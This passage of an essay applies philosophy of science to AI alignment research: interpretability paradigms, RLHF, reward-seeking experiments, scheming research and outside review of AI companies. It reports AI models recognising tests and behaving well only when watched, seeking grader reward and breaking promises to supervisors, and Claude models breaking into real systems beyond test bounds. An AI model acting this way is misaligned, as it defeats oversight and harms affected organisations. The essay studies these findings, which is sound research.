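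A more worrying complaint is that alignment researchers cannot recognise progress. One way to check is to list the older results they now regard as progress and count how many they recognised as progress at the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that a field normally corrects its errors by trying things and seeing them fail, but that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. People might be unable to tell whether the research at any given moment is mostly right or mostly wrong. This worry is fair for the step from present models to much more capable ones, but too strong for methods that people can test safely on present models.

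Finally, some people accept that the field has paradigms and complain that none of them is good enough.

Ammann's *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, a series of posts, examines what kind of problem alignment is and which ways of gaining knowledge suit it. Alignment poses an unusual difficulty because the most important systems do not exist yet. Some researchers experiment on current models, some reason about idealised agents, and some look for lessons in brains, evolution and human societies. The early electricians also had different starting points, each focusing on a different electrical effect, but they could all experiment on the same objects.

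Some writers on alignment conclude that the field must reach normal science before anyone can solve the alignment problem. This comes close to treating Kuhn's work as a recipe for making a field mature, and Kuhn told social scientists that he had never offered one. A better objection to applying Kuhn here is that he wrote about fields that try to discover how nature works, whereas alignment researchers want to build an AI system that is safe to use. But building a safe system requires predicting how neural networks will behave, and Kuhn's conditions apply to that part of the work as much as they apply to machine learning.

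### A paradigm borrowed from neuroscience

People also often apply the label "pre-paradigmatic" to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. In the fullest argument about the label, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) replied that the field has had a paradigm from the start, because it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of networks of simple units.

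Neuroscience and interpretability research both assume that networks represent things, that many neurons can together represent one thing, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. Their methods are also similar. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what single brain cells do by finding the images that excited them most, and interpretability researchers do the same with artificial neurons. To see what stops working, neuroscientists cool or burn a piece of brain and interpretability researchers switch off part of a network. Their prized results are similar too. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

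Sharkey divides the field's history into two "waves", or small paradigms within the large one. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that deep networks had any structure a person could understand, so researchers only had to find some. This wave ran into trouble because some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A likely explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must keep track of three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

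(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the first feature is present, the layer's activity is (1, 0). A later layer can test for each feature by multiplying the activity by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the others, so the network gets the right answer if it treats negative results as absence. If the second and third features appear together, the activity is (−1, 0), and the test gives only 0.5 for each instead of 1. The method therefore works well when features rarely coincide. But the first neuron's activity depends on all three features, so someone who studied that neuron alone would find no single meaning.

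The second wave began around 2022, when researchers adopted a method for separating such features. They train another network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild a layer's activity x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It minimises

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ (which cannot be negative) is how strongly the network uses it, and λ is the penalty for using it. The penalty keeps the number of active entries small, but it also distorts them. If one entry at strength 1 would rebuild the activity perfectly, the expression becomes (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder reports a strength of 0.9. Researchers named this problem shrinkage and soon proposed several repairs. It was a puzzle in Kuhn's sense.

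### The second wave's anomalies

Other problems have been harder to solve. Sharkey thinks the worst is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, even though the whole approach treats features as the basic units of a network.

The dictionary's size also affects what researchers find. A small dictionary misses some features, while a large one splits entries that had looked basic, so an entry for "dog" might become several entries for breeds. Sometimes a specific entry activates in place of a general one. An entry for words that begin with S might not activate on "short" because the entry for "short" already covers it. The penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active entry than for two. This suggests that minimizing the number of active entries is not the same as finding out how the network works.

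Some features seem to need several directions. A model might arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and researchers have no general way of deciding where one such feature ends and the next begins. They also cannot explain within the theory why features lie where they do relative to each other. When a representation seems to spread over several layers, the available remedies contradict each other or fail to resolve the other anomalies. Practical results have been mixed too. A 2025 paper by Smith and colleagues seemed to Sharkey to add one problem too many, and he thinks a crisis has begun, though he grants that good work continues.

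His own group has been developing a possible way out called parameter decomposition. It breaks up the fixed numbers a network learned, whereas sparse autoencoders break up the network's activity, which changes with every input. The pieces must add up to the original network, so the method cannot leave out a mechanism or invent endless finer ones. Each piece should also be simple, and only a few should matter for any one input. If one piece stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, researchers should be able to remove it without affecting an answer about arithmetic. In June 2025 the method did not yet work reliably on large networks, and Sharkey said it was not a third wave.

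His history is good evidence that the field inherited its ideas, but weaker evidence that it went through Kuhnian revolutions. Neuroscientists had known for years about neurons that respond to several different things, which they called "mixed selectivity", and had published on sparse coding in the 1990s. The first crisis ended largely because interpretability researchers caught up with what neuroscientists already knew, whereas in Kuhn's revolutions the answer isn't already known in a neighbouring field.

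Inheriting a paradigm is also not enough to make a field mature, because on Kuhn's later account the paradigm must support steady puzzle-solving. The example of shrinkage suggests that the paradigm interpretability inherited from computational neuroscience sometimes does. But Sharkey himself thinks computational neuroscience has made only modest progress, so interpretability researchers may have inherited its difficulties along with its concepts.

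### Which parent field, and whether the word matters

Sharkey concedes that the answer depends on how the field is classified. He says it has a paradigm if it is treated as a branch of neuroscience, but as a branch of machine learning it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", because it has had to fight for recognition there and has not established an agreed body of facts and practices. He considers both views legitimate and prefers the first partly because of how he came to the subject.

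The field's history makes it harder to choose a definition. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), much of the early mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums, while researchers in language processing, mostly unaware of it, developed their own interpretability methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that some people still use "mechanistic interpretability" only for the work of one community, associated with Anthropic and the online journal Distill, but the paper uses the term to include the others. A narrow definition will make the field look more united than a broad one would.

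Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, agreed that the framework borrowed from neuroscience was wrong. He argued that artificial networks are far easier to experiment on than brains, so researchers should have made more progress with the framework if it were right. He also took Sharkey's case for parameter decomposition, replaced "parameter" with "activation", and found that it read just as well as a case for the existing approach. This is a good criticism of the verbal argument but a weaker one of the method itself, because parameter decomposition requires the pieces to add up to the network, and decomposing activations has no equivalent requirement.

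Shai then asked whether the label should change what anyone does. Sharkey was "not actually sure" that it should. He thought knowing more neuroscience might once have saved the field some time, though not a huge amount.

The commenter TsviBT wanted to keep a word for a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that matter, and suggested "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". Another participant thought it simpler to say that the field lacks good paradigms. TsviBT replied that a single term helps people recognise a kind of field and work out how to behave in it. That would be useful if fields without good paradigms needed similar treatment, but they may not, since one field may need better tools for hard cases and another may need a way to tell success from failure.

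### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would now work on problems that matter for safety and measure its progress with *proxy tasks*, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for goals concerning future ones.

The team's longer account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, starts with Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the usual tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Their method was simple, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

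Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a network's activity with a given number of dictionary entries. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew what that would allow them to do. The team learned more from testing a definite prediction, that a classifier built from a few of these entries would work better on unfamiliar data, and the prediction mostly failed. They still think sparse autoencoders are useful for finding things nobody was looking for.

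One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* welcomed proxy tasks on Kuhnian grounds. Kuhn wrote that a paradigm wins by solving a few problems that practitioners already consider acute, as Franklin's did with the Leyden jar. The comparison holds only if rival groups care about the same task, and some rivals objected to the whole approach. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world and being allowed to consider only plans that would pay off within ten years. He thought much of the field had stopped even trying to reach that kind of understanding. Another commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements.

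In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of full understanding. He argued that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will stop working. He also denied that full understanding is too vague to measure. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit (a set of parts that work together) of more than two dozen attention heads, which contained over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team later explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they had trained new models to have few connections, so some of the gain came from studying models that were easier to explain. Gao admitted that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, which he regarded as room for progress. A commenter replied that no person could keep all the detail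 of a large model in mind, and that hidden structure anywhere in it might overturn an explanation.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the new approach for judging research by two standards, whether it adds understanding and whether it improves a chosen result. The pragmatists compare studying a model's insides with methods that ignore them and take less work. Research that teaches people something but does not win that comparison will tend to disappear. This danger is real, though the two standards can coincide. In one exercise that Google DeepMind's team recommends, researchers give a model a hidden goal and ask colleagues who do not know the goal to discover it. Finding the goal requires some understanding of the model, and both camps can check the answer.

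*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces the quarrel to a philosophical difference. The ambitious side hopes to find the one true algorithm inside a network, while the pragmatic side asks whether an explanation is useful for some purpose. The two sides share most of their tools, and Simon and colleagues describe them as camps within one field. But they don't agree on when they have explained a network, which a shared exemplar would normally settle. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), instead describes three "complementary paradigms": explaining finished models, designing models that are easier to explain, and studying behaviours as they first emerge. This is closer to Mitchell's compatible pluralism than to Kuhn's competing schools. But the survey also calls for stronger scientific standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assessed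 four families of methods against three standards of its own, and none met all three.

### Who belongs to the field

Interpretability researchers roughly agree on what they are studying, but the boundary of AI safety, the wider field that includes most alignment research, is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three ways to draw it. The *Safety Conception* includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The *Catastrophic Conception* limits the field to work on catastrophic harm from future systems, and the *Engineering Conception* limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

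They argue that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked but act on a narrower one, treating work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. They prefer the broad one because it explains what the field's familiar projects have in common and because they expect it to lead to less harm. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text, so a boundary between the two would hide a useful similarity. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, which has been central to the field from the beginning.

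Their argument about harm is weaker than it looks. They imagine a community that chooses projects by how much harm each is expected to prevent, and conclude that any other way of choosing would probably prevent less. This is nearly true by definition if people can estimate how much harm a project would prevent. If people cannot, a group that concentrates on one neglected danger may do more good than one that tries to compare everything. A shared wish to prevent harm is also too general to be a standard for judging research, as was systems analysts' shared wish to improve decisions.

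*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how far AI safety and AI ethics researchers have separated. Safety researchers mostly study how to control advanced systems, while ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and present harms. Some ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Some engineers say that demands for justice are too vague to build into a model.

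Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

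In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people on the same side. The share was lower for each side taken separately, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, because a collaboration between the two sides is included in both sides' totals. These figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 collaborations being within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two.

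Some of this separation comes from the method, because authors are labelled by their papers and co-authors share papers. If two authors have two papers each and wrote one of them together, they share half the evidence for their labels. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison can't show how large it is. More than half of the authors (2,328) had used terms from both lists, which does not suggest two isolated communities.

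Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides, and they call the link between the communities fragile. But the share was still 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration seems to come from the shape of the network rather than the divide. When they removed the 50 best-connected authors, the share fell to 13.2 per cent with the real labels and 14.1 per cent with shuffled ones. A better sign of separation is that 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer collaborations, moderately below the 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

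The study also leaves out preprints, blogs and forums, where much alignment research first appears. Researchers who never write papers together may still read and use each other's work. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* adds that even if the two groups were isolated, this would not show that their aims conflict. To test for a conflict, researchers would have to improve a model by one group's standard and check whether it got worse by the other's.

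### Whether human feedback is an exemplar

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best candidate for a shared model solution in alignment. It addresses the common problem that programmers can recognise good behaviour but can't write a rule for it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, in which people watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.

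The method turns such choices into a score. If r is the score that a second network gives to an output, the usual model for the chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88 per cent. Developers adjust the scoring network until these chances fit the choices people made, then train the main model to produce outputs with high scores. Companies now use this method or related ones to make language models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

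Reinforcement learning from human feedback does much of what Kuhn expected of an exemplar. Students can learn it as a worked problem, and researchers have adapted it, for instance by replacing the human judges with an AI or removing the separate scoring network. It also raises puzzles, such as how to stop a model from earning high scores in unintended ways. But it is not an exemplar for the whole field. Ethics researchers ask whose preferences the developers collected, and people who work on agent foundations may think the technique shapes behaviour but offers little insight into what goals a much more capable system would have.

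Kuhn's four conditions therefore give different results for different parts of alignment:

| | Human feedback | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete predictions | Yes | Yes | Few |
| Consistent success | Where people can judge the output | On some narrow tasks | Not yet |
| A theory that explains the technique's limits | Only in outline | Partial and disputed | Has theories, but few techniques to explain |
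| Improvement that is possible but hard | Yes | Yes | Too early to say |

Work on human feedback comes closest to normal science, and agent foundations best fits the usual picture of a field still looking for its concepts. Alignment as a whole is closer to Masterman's multiple-paradigm science than to a field with no paradigm, because several groups have their own methods and puzzles, but there is no solved problem that they all build on.

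Human feedback has the outline of a theory behind it, which is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use this to explain why the method works on complicated language tasks and why it should fail once a model knows much more than its judges. Research on *scalable oversight* tries to extend the method past that point. In one proposal, two AI systems debate an answer in front of a person who could not assess the answer alone but may be able to tell which side defended its position better.

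Researchers can test such proposals by "sandwiching" a model between two people. Suppose a model knows more medicine than a layperson but less than a doctor. The layperson supervises it using the new technique, and the doctor then checks whether its answers are right. This gives the field a puzzle with a recognisable solution, which it badly needs. But researchers hope to use the successful techniques on models that know more than any doctor, and then nobody will know enough to check the answers as the doctor did.

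## AI alignment judged by prediction, measurement and independent checks

Once nobody can check a model's answers directly, researchers will have to rely on theories whose predictions have held up before, on measurements they have reason to trust, and on outsiders who have looked for mistakes in their work. A field can have all of these without a shared paradigm, so it is fair to judge alignment by them even if the field is pre-paradigmatic.

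### Predicting which traits training will spread

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores them. Training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more common. A model might learn to do the task, or to work out what the grader scores highly. Researchers call a model that aims for a high score from the grader a *reward-seeker*. It is hard to detect because it does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards that.

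One reason to expect varied training to produce reward-seekers is that a habit suited to one kind of task earns rewards only on that kind, whereas guessing what the grader wants can earn them on every kind. Suppose a model starts out 50 times as likely to use the habit suited to a task as to guess what the grader wants, both work equally well, and each round of training increases the weight of whatever it rewards by 10 per cent. After 100 rounds on one kind of task, both weights have grown equally, so the habit is still 50 times as likely.

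Now suppose developers divide the same 100 rounds among ten kinds of task, each with its own habit. Each habit grows for only 10 rounds, by a factor of about 2.6. Thinking about the grader grows for all 100 rounds, by a factor of nearly 13,800, and ends up about 106 times as likely as each habit. This assumes that a model that learns to think about the grader on one kind of task will also do so on the others, and the advantage disappears if it doesn't.

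*Physics of RL*, a post about a more careful toy model, reached the same conclusion more precisely. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to prevail. The boundary between the cases where it prevails and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a framework for measuring such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls the framework "trait selection decomposition" and offers it as a shared basis for testing arguments that had mostly been qualitative. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

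A decomposition can be correct without being informative. For example, an accountant can always divide a change in profit into changes in prices, sales and costs, and the parts will add up whatever happened. The framework would be most useful if researchers could measure the pressures early in a training run and use them to forecast the rest. Apollo Research reports that the framework held across several ways of training models, which is encouraging.

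The prediction about variety is easy to test. Someone could train copies of one model with the same computing power, some on a single kind of task and others on ten or a hundred. If the copies with varied training were no more inclined to seek reward than the rest, the prediction would be wrong. If they learned other general strategies, such as double-checking their work, but not reward-seeking, the framework might survive even though this application of it failed. Even a success would be modest evidence by Meehl's standard, because the prediction specifies only the direction of the effect. The prediction of a straight-line boundary is riskier and therefore a better test.

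### An experiment on reward-seeking

Five months earlier, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, had found a way to measure the trait. They made two versions of a model from the same saved copy. They trained one on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents that swapped the two. They then gave both versions a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A reward-seeker should break the promise more often when it believes that the grader rewards finishing.

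Models may recognise tests and change their behaviour, which is one reason the researchers instilled the beliefs by training instead of stating them in the prompt. They used copies saved at different points while OpenAI was training its model o3 to be more capable, without safety training. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
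|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy might have become more responsive to everyone's wishes, not just the grader's. To check, Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as whether users or the grader prefer double quotation marks, and ran 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents gave two other authorities conflicting preferences.

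These results fit the framework but do not test its prediction about variety, because the experiment compared earlier and later points in one training run. They are not new facts in Lakatos's sense either, because the experiment came first and Alexander Meinke worked on both projects, so the framework's designers knew what it had to explain. Højmark and colleagues did forecast that reward-seeking will increase in future models as companies expand reinforcement learning. That could prove wrong within a year or two, though for now only the companies have the copies needed to test it.

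In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a pseudonymous outsider, vigji (2026), tried the method on another model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. Olmo's developers publish copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, which vigji used for the test. A supporter of the framework would probably reply that Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to produce reward-seekers, and that may be right. By Lakatos's standard, though, the reply would be an ad hoc rescue unless somebody then gave Olmo more varied training and the effect appeared. One failed replication on a different model is weak evidence about o3, but vigji put the code, documents and results online, so others can check the work for mistakes.

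Researchers also disagree about what the experiment detected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally. A model might want approval for its own sake, or it might please the grader to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Both kinds of model would act alike under supervision, but the second would have no reason to please graders who had lost their power over it. The experiment therefore predicts behaviour best under supervision, although developers have more need of predictions about unsupervised behaviour.

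### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1970s several psychologists taught apes to sign, to test whether they could master a natural language. The chimpanzee Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. Her supporters took this for a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who hoped to show that an ape could make sentences, ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. When he reviewed the videotapes, he found that Nim often copied signs his teachers had just made and that his longer strings were mostly repetition.

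In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, could repeat the mistakes of the ape researchers. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits to other agents too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and never developed a strong theory.

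The complaint about human traits matters in practice because different explanations of a failure call for different fixes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt at concealment. Someone who knew only the outcome might instead call the break-ins scheming. Anthropic has an interest in how people describe its models, but if its diagnosis is right, training Claude to be less deceptive would not have fixed the problem.

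Some alignment researchers share the worry about language. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests that the current vocabulary for models' behaviour is holding the science back. He prefers "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside a model that influence its behaviour and that training can strengthen or weaken. This term avoids implying that a model has a plan, and it fits theories about which traits training spreads. But it is only an improvement if researchers can identify these patterns more reliably than they could identify motives.

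Anecdotes are a problem when nobody counts the cases that made no good story, such as all the times Washoe signed two words that meant nothing together. Alignment papers still print striking transcripts. Højmark and colleagues include several, which they label as cherry-picked, but their table of broken promises is based on about 300 trials per condition. AISI also reported a rate when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

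Alignment researchers can also copy a model exactly and train the copies differently, whereas Terrace could not raise Nim twice and change one thing. When Højmark and colleagues applied their measure to a model that had learned to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is better evidence of construct validity than most psychological tests have, because the two models were known to differ in a closely related trait.

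However, both sets of documents made the early copy of o3 break promises much less often than before, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. Comparing the two versions removes much of this effect, but perhaps not all of it.

A defender of scheming research could add that mistakes about apes were harmless, while overlooking a scheming model could be disastrous. That is a good reason to investigate weak suspicions, but not to accept weak evidence after investigating, because developers might then work on the wrong fault. The complaint about theory is harder to answer. It was largely fair in 2025, and the work on training pressures begins to answer it.

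### Who checks the results

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of good practice in ten alignment papers, which covered human feedback, attempts to provoke bad behaviour ("red-teaming"), interpretability and robustness.

| What the paper contained | Papers out of ten | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
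| Adequate disclosure of materials | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0–27.8% |
| Limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |

When none of n papers has a feature, the upper end of this kind of interval is

z² / (n + z²),

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For ten papers this is 3.84/13.84, or 27.8 per cent. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. But the interval allows for more than one paper in four, and it covers only the luck of the draw, not mistakes in classifying the papers, which Navaie did alone. If the planned sample of at least 30 also contained no examples, the limit would fall to about 11 per cent.

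A more serious weakness, which a larger sample would not fix, seems to be that new papers can seldom meet Navaie's standard. Navaie counted a paper as verified only if it cited an outside replication, audit or red-team study of its own central claim, and nobody else has had time to test a new paper's claim. For example, the attempt to repeat the reward-seeking experiment on Olmo came out more than four months after the original, so it would not count. Papers in psychology or chemistry might also score close to zero, but Navaie did not examine any for comparison. Looking for later attempts to repeat papers that are two or three years old would be more informative.

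Navaie proposes eight norms for alignment research. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and models where this is safe, and report failures along with successes. They would match the strength of each claim to the evidence and maintain shared datasets. They would invite red-team reviews, keep a running list of uncertainties, and label speculation as speculation. For any major safety claim, they would also commission at least one replication by a team that is trying to prove the result wrong.

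In a trial on eight papers, agreement between scorers was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So people can apply the scheme fairly consistently, but nobody has shown that papers with high scores are right more often. A list of uncertainties is also easy to fill in badly. The hostile replication is the most valuable of these proposals because it is the hardest to fake, which also makes it the most expensive.

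Some outside checking already happens at AI companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

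Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is more useful than a simple pass because readers learn what the reassurance depends on. If limited ability is what makes the models safe, the conclusion will no longer hold as the models improve.

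METR (2026) had also agreed with the conclusion but not the argument of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating research, which it reviewed in May. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but evidence from after the model's release persuaded it.

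### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but could not collect evidence of their own.

METR had much more access for a study it published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could publish less of what it saw. Although the reviewers were free to give their main conclusions about risk, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and publishing the evidence could itself have been dangerous, but outsiders cannot check the reviewers' conclusions without it.

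Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares METR to financial auditors, who would have to step aside over such ties, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR's reviews are too critical to be a formality, but Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything.

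Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about it are too vague for anyone to verify. Because an audit makes little sense under those conditions, Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Producing evidence before auditing seems the right order for an immature field. Regnault also had to find out which thermometers agreed with one another before anyone could certify one.

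### Whether the criteria suit a preventive field

Most of the criteria come from fields that try to explain what happens, whereas alignment researchers have to show that certain things will not happen. Navaie argues that they therefore cannot simply adopt the standards of ordinary AI research, where a success rate of 99.9 per cent is excellent.

Rare failures mainly weaken the criterion of consistent success. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million trials without a failure under realistic conditions. Choosing those conditions is harder than running the trials. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like the four break-ins. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found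 the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents amount to one in 120 million transcripts, but few of those transcripts can have given a model the chance to break into anything. The comparable figure in AISI's exercise was nine in 43.

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft safety. Engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, and demonstrating that directly would take 3 billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Instead, they list the ways a system can fail and add backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is wrong if the failures have a common cause, and a copy of an AI model that monitors another copy may share its faults. Navaie also points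 out that alignment researchers have no complete list of failure modes to start from.

Alignment researchers can still be expected to run severe tests, in which they predict where a system is most likely to fail and then try to make it fail there. Medicine adds surveillance after approval. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, withdrew it after doctors' reports showed that it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one child in 10,000, too rarely for the original trials to establish. Surveillance suits alignment failures that people can notice and reverse, but it offers no protection against a failure that would leave nobody able to withdraw the model.

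Companies also replace their models constantly, so measurements of one model do not build on those of the last, and replication loses some of its value. It becomes more important to predict how later models will behave from evidence about earlier ones. Anthropic relied on such prediction as early as 2025, when, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated range. Anthropic's 2026 report also uses experience with earlier models to support one claim, but lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

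Regulators let manufacturers update flu vaccines for new strains without repeating a full-scale trial, because the manufacturing process stays the same and antibody levels are a reasonable guide to protection. Alignment researchers would need a similar marker, one that had predicted the behaviour of several earlier models and that they could measure in a new one. The measure of reward-seeking is a candidate, but it does not yet have such a record. The need to judge new models is also a reason to value theories of training over facts about particular models, since a theory that holds for one generation has some chance of holding for the next.

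Alignment is partly engineering, so it can also make progress without the explanatory theory that Kuhn and Lakatos wanted, as deep learning did. Measurement and outside checks then matter more, because nobody can rely on theory instead. Engineers often organise them in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's eight claims resemble one, and the format helped METR's reviewers point out where the support was weak. But a safety case still needs some theory, because it has to cover conditions that nobody has tested.

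Finally, companies will not wait for the field to mature before releasing models. This weakens any criterion that requires patience, including Lakatos's willingness to let a programme recover and Kuhn's advice to wait. It also creates the outside demand for answers that Ravetz warned about, though the company asking often employs the researchers. Such pressure makes independent checks more important but also easier to skip.

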